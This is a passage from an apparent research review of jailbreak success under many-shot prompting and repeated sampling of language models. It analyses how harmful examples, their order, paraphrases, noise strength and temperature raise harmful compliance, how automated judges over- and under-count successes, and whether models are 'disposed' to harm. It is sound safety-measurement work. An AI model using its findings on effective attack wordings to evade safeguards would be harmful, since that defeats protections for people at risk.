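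The advantage of the Bayesian law is that its parameters are interpretable, so it can separate a change in a model's prior from a change in the probabilities the model gives to typical text from each generator. When the researchers fine-tuned the small models on text from one generator, modest training changed mainly the priors, and the larger of these models needed more training before their priors shifted. Heavier training also changed the text probabilities. Preference optimisation changed these probabilities for all five generators, including the favoured one, and made every formula fit worse.

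Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three malign personality traits. Instruction tuning had lowered the fitted prior of the harmful behaviours. But with enough examples, the posterior still rose to its maximum in both versions, so the tuning had not prevented the model from learning the behaviours in context. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training changes the intercept but not the exponent. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the priors come from a formula that fits no better than the alternatives. The experiments on small models also suggest that more or different training could change more than the prior.

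### Averaging and drift

Other explanations do not require the model to choose between behaviours. Anil and colleagues analysed a toy model of in-context learning that includes induction heads as a special case. Induction heads are attention components that find earlier occurrences of a pattern and copy what came next. In the toy model, one attention head averages summaries of the examples, and the later layers use only that average to answer the question. With n examples, random differences between them make the average differ from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n. To a first approximation, deviations in opposite directions cancel, leaving an expected effect proportional to 1/n. The chance of a harmful answer therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1.

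The toy model explains why a power law might appear, but its exponent is far above the 0.08 implied by the curve for long harmful answers, unless that curve has a high floor. Arora and colleagues object that formulas with a finite value at zero examples fit real models better than a plain power law. This objection is weak because the difference in fit was small and the toy model's derivation applies only when there are many examples.

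Chen and colleagues propose that the examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. They recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for a fixed harmful request preceded by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples, and projected them onto a plane that separates ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. As the number of examples grew, the request's activations moved step by step from the harmful side to the harmless side. This suggests that the models increasingly processed the request as if it were harmless, rather than recognising it as harmful and answering anyway.

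The observed drift is clearer than the researchers' explanation of it. They argue mathematically that each example has a similar effect to one step of training on it, but the argument relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. Their formula for the resulting shift also averages the steps, so sixteen identical examples would move the request no further than one unless the step size also grew.

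Drift is also compatible with selection. If a model represents the log odds of harmful behaviour along some direction in its activations, accumulating evidence would look like steady movement in that direction. Bigelow and colleagues' steering results are consistent with this, since adding a vector had much the same effect as changing the prior. The explanations differ more clearly over behaviour the model did not learn in pretraining, which fine-tuning can create but selection cannot. Tests on harmful requests rarely distinguish them, because base models can usually already produce harmful text.

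### Tests with mixed examples

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the posterior-odds formula to seven models that accept images as well as text. They found that harmful answers became more common as they added harmful examples, and took this as support for the formula, but almost any explanation predicts an increase. The formula makes the more specific prediction that every example adds the same amount to the log odds. The table shows their rates for image attacks on two of the models, converted to log odds.

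| Harmful examples | Qwen3-VL-8B: rate | Log odds | GPT-5.4: rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% | −1.03 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| 4 | 49.2% | −0.03 | 33.6% | −0.68 |
| 8 | 57.7% | 0.31 | 44.5% | −0.22 |
| 12 | 65.0% | 0.62 | 52.2% | 0.09 |

The first four examples added about 1.0 to the log odds for both models, and each later group of four added between 0.3 and 0.5. The first four also had the largest effect in all 21 combinations of model and attack type. These results favour a discount on later examples, like Bigelow and colleagues', over constant evidence per example. Some of the slowdown could also arise if a model sometimes refuses even when the context has selected the harmful behaviour, which would keep the rate below 100%. Because the models already gave harmful answers at least a tenth of the time without examples, the data provide little evidence about behaviours with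 a very low prior.

Benign examples acted as counter-evidence, as the selection account predicts. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers 49% of the time after four harmful examples, and 41% of the time after four harmful and four benign ones. With two harmful and six benign examples, the rate was 27%, about the same as with no examples.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two behaviours inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They grouped its internal states under different contexts into clusters and found that two clusters fit the states better than one, three or four, even after a penalty for complexity. A mixture of safe and harmful behaviour would produce this result. However, the states came from the model's responses, and refusals differ so much from compliant answers that the two might form separate clusters even if the mixture explanation were wrong.

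Changing the order of the examples is a stricter test. If examples are independent evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply to the same product in any order. Dai and Patel put 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples in the context and changed only their order. Gemma-4-31B complied with harmful requests most often when the harmful examples came last, and its compliance rate varied by 35 percentage points between arrangements. The difference was about 19 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 13 for OLMo-3.1-32B. GPT-OSS-20B resisted in every arrangement.

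These differences rule out the simplest selection model for three of the four language models. They also rule out an attention head that averages all the examples equally, as in Anil and colleagues' toy model. Something like fine-tuning explains them more easily, since the latest training steps can partly undo earlier ones. But a Bayesian learner would also favour recent examples if it assumed that an author's behaviour can change partway through a text. Zhang and colleagues concluded that only the total evidence matters, not when it appears, but they had spread the examples over several turns rather than reordering them.

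Dai and Patel's harmless examples are harder to interpret than refusals, because both a safe assistant and one that complies with everything would help with an ordinary request. Such examples might not be evidence for either kind of assistant, which fits their lack of effect on OLMo. In Dai and Patel's regression, 31 harmless examples cut the odds of harmful compliance by about half for Llama and Gemma, and raised them by about 12% for GPT-OSS. The selection account can fit all these results by giving harmless examples a different likelihood ratio in each model, but it does not predict them unless someone measures the ratios independently.

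The effect of meaningless text is harder to explain, since such text should favour neither behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that filling the context of Llama 3.1 models with dummy Latin text produced harmful answers at least as often as filling it with harmful examples. The filler, combined with the unsafe instruction in their prompts, may have weakened the models' refusals. So a long context can apparently increase harmful output in a way that neither selection nor learning from examples explains.

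Dai and Patel's tests of OLMo at different stages of training also challenge the idea that post-training changes only the prior. Before preference optimisation, 31 harmless examples raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%, but afterwards they had no detectable effect. If preference optimisation had only lowered the prior, compliance would have become rarer, but the examples would still have raised its odds by the same proportion. Preference optimisation must therefore have changed the evidence that the model drew from the examples.

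Reducing the evidence that each harmful example provides would be a more effective defence than lowering the prior. With the original prior of 10^-6, cutting r from 4 to 1.1 raises the number of examples needed for even odds from 10 to 145. Making the prior a million times smaller while keeping r at 4 raises that number only to 20. In these terms, Ackerman and Panickssery's training brought r close to 1 for insults, at least for prompts of the lengths they tested.

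## What eventual success on nearly every request implies

If post-training only lowers the prior of a harmful behaviour, the behaviour stays in the model, and enough attempts should bring it out. Repeated sampling seems to confirm this, since for some models nearly every request eventually drew a harmful answer. One can turn that result into an argument about what a model is disposed to do:

1. With enough attempts, nearly every harmful request gets a harmful answer.
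2. So every harmful behaviour has a per-attempt rate large enough to matter.
3. That rate is a property of the model.
4. So the model is disposed to the behaviour.

Researchers have mostly made more cautious claims. Hughes and colleagues infer from their trends that varied attempts may eventually succeed on any request, but say this needs confirming with far more attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out.

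### Judge errors and audits

Repeated attempts eventually succeed on nearly every request for only some models. Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to most requests in 10,000 attempts with the prompt unchanged, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no harmful answer to half of the requests in 10,000 attempts with the prompt varied.

When nearly every request seems to succeed, some of the successes may be the judge's mistakes. False successes accumulate by the same formula as real ones. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests will have at least one false success after 10,000 attempts each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A judge that is right about 99% of harmless answers may be accurate enough to measure a 30% success rate on single attempts, but it produces the same 63% after only 100 attempts.

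Biroli checked how often this happens. Qwen2.5-3B had answered 10,000 noisy versions of each of 400 requests, and two automated judges had labelled the four million answers. Biroli labelled 500 of these answers by hand in a blind audit and set aside 37 as unclear. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in degraded form.

| Judges' verdict | Answers in the group | Harmful, of those labelled by hand |
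|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite Guardian, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite Guardian, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting for the size of each group, Biroli agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The 20 hardest requests matter most because they decide whether the success rate gets close to 100%. On those requests, only about 2% of the answers that Granite Guardian alone flagged were harmful. False alarms of this kind made up about 1.4% of all answers to the hardest requests and nearly 4% of answers to the others. Because the false-alarm rate differed between requests, subtracting a constant rate would not have corrected the results.

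Stricter judging reduced the success rate on these 400 requests only moderately. After 10,000 attempts, the rate was 100% according to Granite Guardian, 99% according to HarmBench and 90% when both judges had to agree. On another set of 200 requests, with 1,950 attempts each, it was 57% according to HarmBench and 33% when both had to agree. Whether repeated attempts succeed on nearly every request therefore depends on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge.

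Judges also miss harmful answers. Biroli labelled 96 unflagged answers and found three harmful. Unflagged answers make up 95% of the total, so at that rate roughly 120,000 of them would be harmful, compared with about 29,000 in all the flagged groups together. An estimate based on three answers is very uncertain, but even if only 1% of unflagged answers were harmful, the low end of Biroli's confidence interval, the judges would have missed more harmful answers than they caught. Some requests counted as failures under the strictest rule may therefore have succeeded.

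Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of judging on a smaller scale. They asked Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording and drew 100 answers to each. The success rate depended heavily on how they judged the answers:

| Method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with detailed scoring instructions | 50% |
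| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The phrase list counted incoherent text as successful when it happened to contain words from the request. In the same paper's tests of translated requests, the success rate was 96% by the phrase list and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the answers selected for one model and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English.

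However, repetition still had an effect under stricter judging. Llama 2's success rate was zero by all three automated methods with a single answer per request, and it rose to 50% with repeated sampling by the Qwen3 judge's count. The 42% is a rough figure based on one author's subjective judgement. Nguyen and colleagues do not determine how much of the rise comes from harmful answers and how much from incoherent ones that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

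Judges' false alarms cannot explain success rates of 78% or 89%, because Hughes and colleagues read the flagged answers themselves and rejected the false alarms. Their program had already excluded flagged answers that were 50 words or shorter or that mostly repeated the request. That left at most one final answer per request to read, or 159 per model. Their standard for harm was lenient, but the check supports a weaker version of the starting claim: several leading models of 2024 gave at least somewhat harmful answers to most of the requests in one test set.

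Researchers could use a similar check on studies that repeat an unchanged prompt. They need only one confirmed success per request, so they could read flagged answers until they found a real one. With a judge as unreliable as Granite Guardian was on the hardest requests, they would have to read about 50 flagged answers per success.

### Whether the answers are any use

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be wrong. This is hard to measure directly, because checking dangerous instructions takes expertise and few people have access to a version of the model without safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions instead. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions on mathematics or biology, used eight known attacks to get past the refusals, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model. The jailbreak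 tax is the share of accuracy lost:

(original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

Refusals do not count in the second figure, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The tax varied widely between attacks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack in which another model rewrote the request had a tax of 91%, so only about 8% of the resulting answers were correct. Many-shot prompting and a simple contrary instruction had almost no tax. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to its tax, and larger models did not have lower taxes.

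The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful, which triggered the model's own safety training. Here the largest loss in accuracy was 26% compared with problems reworded in an equally odd but harmless way, so the strange wording alone does not explain the loss.

None of the eight attacks was simple repeated sampling, so these results are only indirect evidence about it. Repeated sampling does not change the question, which removes one likely source of error. But the rare answers that are not refusals may be poor for other reasons, as the incoherent ones from Llama 2 were.

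Someone who draws thousands of answers also has to find the good one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Large Language Monkeys*, using mathematics and programming tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of 128 competition mathematics problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when the researchers selected one answer automatically, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the extra attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

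A person who wants dangerous instructions but cannot tell good ones from bad has the same difficulty. The difficulty is smaller when the person can test the result, as with a computer program, and it does not arise when the text itself does the harm, as with a threat or harassment. Low usefulness therefore lowers the rate that matters, but only for some requests.

### Positive rates and rates that matter

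Brown and colleagues point out that, with unlimited samples, a model that gives every sequence a positive probability will eventually solve every problem. The same reasoning makes eventual success on every harmful request trivial, even for a very safe model. A model's rate of harmful output matters only if someone can make enough attempts to have a reasonable chance of success.

When p is small, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success. The table assumes 1,000 attempts per second, far more than most people could make.

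| Per-attempt rate | Attempts for an even chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 6,900 | 7 seconds |
| 10^-8 | 69 million | 19 hours |
| 10^-12 | 690 billion | 22 years |
| 10^-16 | 6.9 quadrillion | 220,000 years |

A test with 100 attempts per request would count all of these rates as zero, and a test with 10,000 would not reliably detect any of them. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that sampling cannot measure rates much smaller than one over the number of samples.

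Extending a fitted curve does not fill this gap. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's power law continued unchanged beyond 10,000 varied attempts, reaching a 95% success rate would take about 3 million attempts per request, and reaching 99% would take about a billion. Hughes and colleagues tested their forecasts only over a tenfold increase in attempts, whereas the 99% estimate extends the curve over a 100,000-fold increase. The measurements are equally consistent with 5% of the requests never succeeding.

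Eventual success on nearly every request in a test set also does not show that a model can produce every harmful behaviour. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of mathematics problems on one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. Yet none of the eight Pythia models they tested, including one 75 times larger, solved any programming contest problems within 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Similarly, a model may produce insults easily but have no realistic chance of producing a working plan for something it knows little about.

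But in Nguyen and colleagues' test, the program sampled from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and also cut off the tail beyond 90% of the probability. Every token in the harmful answers was therefore fairly likely where it occurred, so the measured successes can't be dismissed as flukes from the far tail of the distribution. If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts, those near the middle of the set have success rates of around 0.7% per attempt, which is high enough to matter to almost anyone. The evidence supports substantial rates for many of the tested requests, but we can infer little from it about the ones that never succeeded.

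### Whether the rate belongs to the model

When a tester varies the wording at random, the measured rate for a request is an average:

p = Σ q(w)·p(w)

Here q(w) is the probability that the tester's procedure picks wording w, and p(w) is the model's rate of harmful answers to that wording. The model and its sampling settings determine p(w), but the tester chooses q. If the tester sends one unchanged prompt, q is 1 for that prompt and the result describes only the model's response to it. If the tester varies the wording, the test also searches over inputs, and a different search gives a different rate for the same model.

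Biroli's tests show how much the rate can depend on the search. For 100 requests to Qwen2.5-3B, the median rate was 0.1% at the lowest noise strength and 4.5% at twice that strength. Llama-3.1-8B was more sensitive, and its median rate rose from zero to 18% when the noise strength increased by about 30%. Biroli set the noise for each model to produce typical rates between 1% and 5%, so a rate of 3% partly reflects that calibration. Biroli therefore treats the fitted parameters as a measure of a model's resistance to one kind of variation.

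When a search adapts to earlier answers, its effect is even harder to separate from the model's own vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B. One repeatedly rewrote requests and succeeded 64% of the time, while the other placed them in a fictional setting and succeeded 32% of the time. They then limited each attack to five candidate answers per request, which also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. Its success rate fell to 16%, while the fictional-setting attack's rose to 66%. The same model therefore appeared more vulnerable to rewriting in the first test and to fictional settings in the second.

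Every harmful answer still came from the model. The random changes in Hughes and colleagues' tests left the requests readable, and a model that reliably recognised a request's meaning would refuse every version. A positive average shows that the model's p(w) is above zero for some readable wordings, but the size of that average depends on both the model and the search.

Comparisons between models under the same procedure are more reliable. Brown and colleagues plotted success against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted left or right. The shift indicates how many times more attempts one model needs than another for the same result. It describes a model better than the shape does, because the models share the shape, which depends largely on how difficulty varies among the problems. The shift could change under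 a different search procedure, so it is safest to report it for several procedures.

### The same curve for correct answers

Brown and colleagues' mathematics results follow roughly the same power law as the attack results. The fit was good for most tasks and models but poor for some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. The power law also describes a weak model's occasional correct answers to mathematics problems, so it can't be a sign of a hidden inclination towards harm.

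For comparison, Pythia-160M eventually gave a correct final answer to more than half of the mathematics problems. Few people would say that it tends to solve them, though, because it failed on more than 99% of single attempts. Some of its successes may have been lucky guesses, since the test checked only the final answer. A program that passes a set of hidden tests is harder to guess, and the Pythia models never produced one.

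A good objection to this comparison is that researchers often treat occasional correct answers as evidence of an ability that better training or selection could bring out. By the same standard, occasional harmful answers are evidence of an ability to cause harm, which an attacker with a good way to check answers could exploit. That is a reasonable conclusion about what the model can do, but the growth curve does not establish the stronger claim that the model is disposed to do it.

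### Dispositions as proportions

Philosophers use "disposition" for properties such as fragility, which a glass has even while it sits safely in a cupboard. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that no single conditional of the form "it would break if dropped" can define fragility, however precisely one specifies the drop. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner, at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. The block is not fragile, even though it would break in that case. A crystal glass is still fragile if one particular way of dropping it would leave it whole.

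On their account, an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the specific cases those circumstances cover. Unlike a single conditional, this account also allows for degrees, so one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the cases.

Language models raise a difficulty for this account because their answers are random. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however it is dropped. It is surely fragile, yet there is no way of dropping it in which it definitely would break. Likewise, a model that gave harmful answers to every prompt 90% of the time would have no disposition to do so, if a prompt counted only when it made harm certain. Vetter's solution is to define each case so finely that it includes the outcome of the chance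 event. The proportion is then the average rate:

proportion = Σ v(x)·p(x)

where v(x) is the weight of prompt x among the relevant cases, and the weights add up to 1.

For a single prompt, the proportion is its per-attempt rate. If a prompt draws one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, the model is far more disposed to refuse than to comply, even though a persistent attacker will probably succeed.

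Over a range of prompts, the proportion corresponds to the success rate on one attempt, not to the rate after thousands, and the two can be very different. In the earlier worked example, the set of requests with equal rates reached almost 100% success by 1,000 attempts, while the set with unequal rates reached only 89%. Yet their average success rates on one attempt were 1.5% and 23%, respectively. The set with nearly complete success therefore shows a weaker disposition, by a factor of about 16.

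A model's disposition to give at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts at the same request is little evidence of how it responds to someone who asks once. A defender of the original argument could count each set of 10,000 attempts as one case, and nearly all cases may then include a harmful answer. Similarly, 10,000 sets of ten tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly include at least one set of ten heads, but this doesn't make the coin biased towards heads. The redefined disposition does matter to a provider facing persistent attackers.

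The prompts also have to be weighted. Most possible strings are gibberish, so counting them all equally would be useless to a provider. Weighting by a harmful test set, by the requests real attackers send, or by all ordinary use could give very different proportions for the same model.

The word "suitable" leaves further room for disagreement. Vetter notes that a typical fragile glass might break in 70% of the cases where someone drops it, but in under 1% of all situations, since it mostly sits safely in a cupboard. Manley and Wasserman accept that a man who becomes violent on a third of evenings is disposed to do so. Because these proportions vary so widely, a low rate does not by itself rule out a disposition. An aircraft engine that failed on one flight in a thousand would count as dangerously unreliable, and a provider that receives a million harmful requests a day might reasonably say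 the same of a model that failed at that rate. Vetter objects that the account gives no rule for choosing the proportion. A claim that a model is disposed to cause harm is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the prompts, their weights and the threshold.

Even with all of these fixed, the average doesn't show how the rates are distributed. Suppose one model has a rate of 0.001 on each of 1,000 equally weighted prompts, and another has a rate of 1 on one prompt and zero on the rest. Both average 0.001. Manley and Wasserman also consider counting the cases in which an object would probably break. Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for the probability within a case and one for the share of cases. For language models, the extra threshold is useful because it distinguishes these two models. If "probably" means more than half the time, the count is zero for the first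 model and one in 1,000 for the second, which resembles the concrete block. A developer who found the second model's one bad prompt could try to fix it, but the first model would have to improve on all 1,000.

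## A uniform noise floor or reachable modes

A real model might fail rarely on every prompt or often on a few. The growth curve alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that hold the wording or the temperature fixed, or that examine the model's internals.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Let p(b, w) be the per-attempt rate when someone sends request b in wording w, where the wording is the whole prompt, including any random changes to its text.

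- Under a uniform noise floor, p(b, w) is about the same small number ε for every request and every wording.
- Under an uneven noise floor, p(b, w) is about ε_b. Each request has its own small rate, and rewording it makes little difference.
- Under reachable modes, p(b, w) is close to zero for most wordings of a request but large for a particular set of them, which ordinary use seldom enters.

The cut-off for "large" here is a rate of 10%, though any cut-off is arbitrary if rates vary smoothly. Nguyen and colleagues' "probabilistic suppression" is compatible with all three hypotheses, since harmful answers keep some probability under each.

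Suppose a tester draws wordings at random. Let m be the share of those wordings that fall in the mode, h the average rate inside it and ℓ the average rate outside. The average rate for the request is

p̄ = m·h + (1 − m)·ℓ

With m = 0.01, h = 0.3 and ℓ = 0, the average is 0.003. An uneven floor with ε_b = 0.003 has the same average, so it gives the same chance of success within any number of attempts.

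Resampling can separate them. If a random wording draws a harmful answer, the tester can send exactly that wording again. Wordings with high rates are more likely to have produced the first success, in proportion to their rates, so the expected rate on the second try is

r = Σ q(w)·p(w)² / Σ q(w)·p(w) = p̄ + Var(p)/p̄

where q(w) is the probability that the tester picks wording w, and Var(p) is the variance of the rate across wordings. If wording makes no difference, the variance is zero and r equals p̄. If every wording in the mode has a rate of 0.3 and the rest have a rate of zero, r is 0.3, a hundred times the average.

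| Measurement | Uniform floor | Uneven floor | Reachable modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests with no success yet | Falls exponentially | Can fall as a power law | Can fall as a power law |
| Same requests hard in every run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resampling a wording that worked | Same tiny rate | The request's average rate | Far above the request's average |
| Varied wording at temperature 0 | Almost never works | Works at once or never | Works for some wordings |
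| Ordinary paraphrases | Same rate | Same rate | Very different rates |
| Model's state before it answers | Predicts nothing | Predicts differences between requests | Predicts differences between wordings |

### Differences between requests

A uniform floor requires one exponential curve for the whole set of requests, but Hughes and colleagues measured a very different curve on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also found that the number of attempts each request needed was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. With one shared rate, 90% of the successes would fall within a range whose ends differ by a factor of about 60, but the actual counts ran from a handful of attempts to thousands.

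Differences also appear when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, each run under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model refused 83% of the time overall. For 68% of the prompts, it made the same decision all 20 times. For the other 32%, or 27% according to a different judge, the decision changed at least once. If every prompt had the same 83% chance of refusal, only about 2.5% would have gotten the same decision all 20 times.

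The hard requests are largely the same from run to run. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds, the rank correlations in difficulty between runs were 0.78 and 0.86. If the noise floor were uniform, luck alone would decide which requests took longest, and the correlations would be near zero. The correlations between most pairs of different models, at 0.6 to 0.8, are not much lower. Chance must account for some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, since each run gives only one count per request.

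So difficulty depends partly on the individual request, and the topic explains little of it. In Biroli's test of 200 HarmBench requests on a small Qwen model, the natural logarithm of the rate had a standard deviation of 0.77 across all requests and 0.66 within the six topic categories.

These results rule out a uniform noise floor at any rate high enough to explain the successes. They fit an uneven floor and reachable modes equally well.

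### Sending a successful wording again

Hughes and colleagues took the prompts that had produced a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times. The table compares the results with the single rate that a uniform floor would need to match each model's success after 10,000 attempts.

| Model | Rate needed for a uniform floor | Harmful on resampling, temperature 1 | Harmful on resampling, temperature 0 |
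|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.015% | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.026% | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.030% | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.022% | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.010% | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.007% | 14.9% | 15.0% |

(The paper also gives several averages, which are inconsistent with one another and with these figures.) At temperature 1, the resampling rates are roughly 900 to 3,000 times what a uniform noise floor would allow.

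An uneven floor, in which the requests that succeeded were simply easy ones, cannot explain the high resampling rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If wording made no difference, the 78% of requests that succeeded would have had an average success rate of 46% from the start, so at least 36% of all requests would have succeeded on the first attempt. Only 34% had succeeded after 50 attempts. The same calculation for Gemini 1.5 Pro gives at least 7.4% on the first attempt, but reaching that level took about 50 attempts. For GPT-4o it gives at least 22%, compared with 42% after 50 attempts, so an uneven floor remains a possible explanation for that model.

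Success depended more on which wording came up than on which answer the model then sampled. A wording that works 46% of the time needs two or three attempts, whereas a request of middling difficulty for Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 250 attempts with random wordings. Hughes and colleagues conclude instead that the method succeeds by exploiting randomness in the system rather than by finding reliable harmful patterns. Few of the successful wordings did work every time, and on every model, resampling them at temperature 1 failed more often than it succeeded. But an unreliable wording can still be far more likely than most others to produce harmful output.

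Their stronger evidence is that they could not find what the successful wordings had in common. Models given lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts identified no difference between them. For spoken requests, the researchers trained classifiers to predict success from the changes made to the recording and from the original audio. The best classifier ranked a random success above a random failure 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a problem for the idea of modes, which needs an independent way to identify the successful wordings in advance. If "mode" only means "whichever wordings turned out to have high rates", any variation would count as evidence for one.

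Spoken requests also fit the idea less well because at least half of the successful recordings worked by chance and usually failed when resampled. Successful recordings drew harmful answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash in about 15% of resamples on average, but the median was only about 2%. A minority of much more effective recordings raised the average.

The judge can also distort such figures. If a wording always draws a borderline answer and the judge flags such answers half the time, the resampling rate will be 50% even though the model behaves consistently. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measured this effect with two automated judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one reduced attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, but there was no reduction with the judge at temperature 0.

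### What temperature changes

At temperature 0, almost nothing except the wording can change the outcome. Success with varied wording hardly fell at that setting for Claude 3 Opus, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model most affected in the text tests, it fell from 50% of requests to 22%. If harmful answers came from rare unlucky draws, they would have almost disappeared.

An uneven floor cannot explain this either. At temperature 0, if wording made no difference, each request would succeed on the first attempt or never, and the curve would be flat. Hughes and colleagues found nearly flat curves when they repeated the plain wording, but steep ones when they varied it. Small numerical differences between runs on commercial servers do cause some variation, but they judged this a minor contribution.

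The resampling results at temperature 0 support the same conclusion. At that setting, most successful wordings worked nearly always or nearly never. The 51.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore means that, for about half of these wordings, choosing the model's most probable token at each step leads to a harmful answer, though that answer need not be more likely than all refusals combined. If refusals can start in ten ways with a probability of 9% each, a compliant opening with a probability of 10% is still the most likely one, but even a 10% rate is far above 0.015%.

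Later results on temperature are consistent with this, but the data are weaker. Monteuuis and colleagues raised the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 for four attacks on five open models, and success rates changed by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Their evaluation set had only ten prompts, so a different outcome on one prompt changed the success rate in a single run by 10 points.

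Biroli's barrier formula, e^(−α − η/T), gives one explanation for why temperature affects some wordings of a request much more than others. The temperature T divides only η, the part that depends on the wording. Changing T therefore changes the rate of harmful output by a large factor where that output is rare, but very little where the wording already brings the rate close to the maximum for that request. For example, if α = 2, a wording with a rate of 0.1% at temperature 1 has a rate of 0.0007% at temperature 0.5 and 0.5% at 1.5. A wording with a rate of 12% at temperature 1 has a rate of 11% at 0.5 and 13% at 1.5.

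To test this, Biroli sent the same noisy versions of 100 requests to Qwen2.5-3B at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. The formula's predictions, made from the data at temperature 1, had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of an alternative in which temperature also acts on α. However, the formula cannot hold down to temperature 0. It implies that the rate for every wording with a positive η approaches zero as T does, but Hughes and colleagues still had a high success rate at temperature 0 against most of the commercial models they tested.

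### Ordinary paraphrases

Most people wouldn't type randomly distorted text, so Angell and colleagues tested more natural changes. They had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get past a refusal. They then used importance sampling to estimate the per-attempt rate for each paraphrase.

The rates often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5×10^-12 with the original wording and 1.5×10^-3 with the most harmful paraphrase, about 300 million times higher. For another request, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, from about one in 10 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

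Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the contrast, so direct sampling is a useful check. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

| Model | Harmful answer to the original | Harmful answer to the worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

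Both kinds of noise floor predict equal columns. The paraphrases may not always have asked for the same thing, though. Some drop the first person or soften the stated intention, and a model may reasonably answer a general question about a harmful practice more readily than a request for help with it. Part of the difference between the columns could therefore come from a change of meaning. That would make the model's sensitivity more understandable, but its rate would still depend heavily on how people phrase a request.

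The low estimates also limit how high a uniform floor could be. If Phi-4 has a minimum rate that applies to every prompt, it cannot be above about 5×10^-12. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts per second would need more than four years for an even chance of success. Importance sampling can underestimate such rates, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even a floor a thousand times higher could not account for any of the successes in tests of 10,000 attempts.

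Modes, defined as harmful-answer rates above 10%, do not explain all of those successes either. With the wording unchanged, Llama-3.2-1B gave at least one harmful answer to almost every request, including many that it refused on the most likely path. Plain requests can evidently draw harmful answers at rates of one in a hundred or one in a thousand. For such a small model, an uneven noise floor describes the response to plain requests fairly well.

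### Predicting the rate before the model answers

Biroli's experiments provide an independent way to identify dangerous wordings, which Hughes and colleagues lacked. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Biroli took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before Qwen2.5-3B began its answer, and fitted a linear formula to predict how far each noisy version's rate would be above or below the average for its request.

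In a detailed run with 60 requests and 1,000 answers to each noisy version, the formula explained 69% of the variance in the logarithm of the success rate on requests not used to fit it. If the success rate did not depend on wording, there would be no differences in the rate for the formula to predict.

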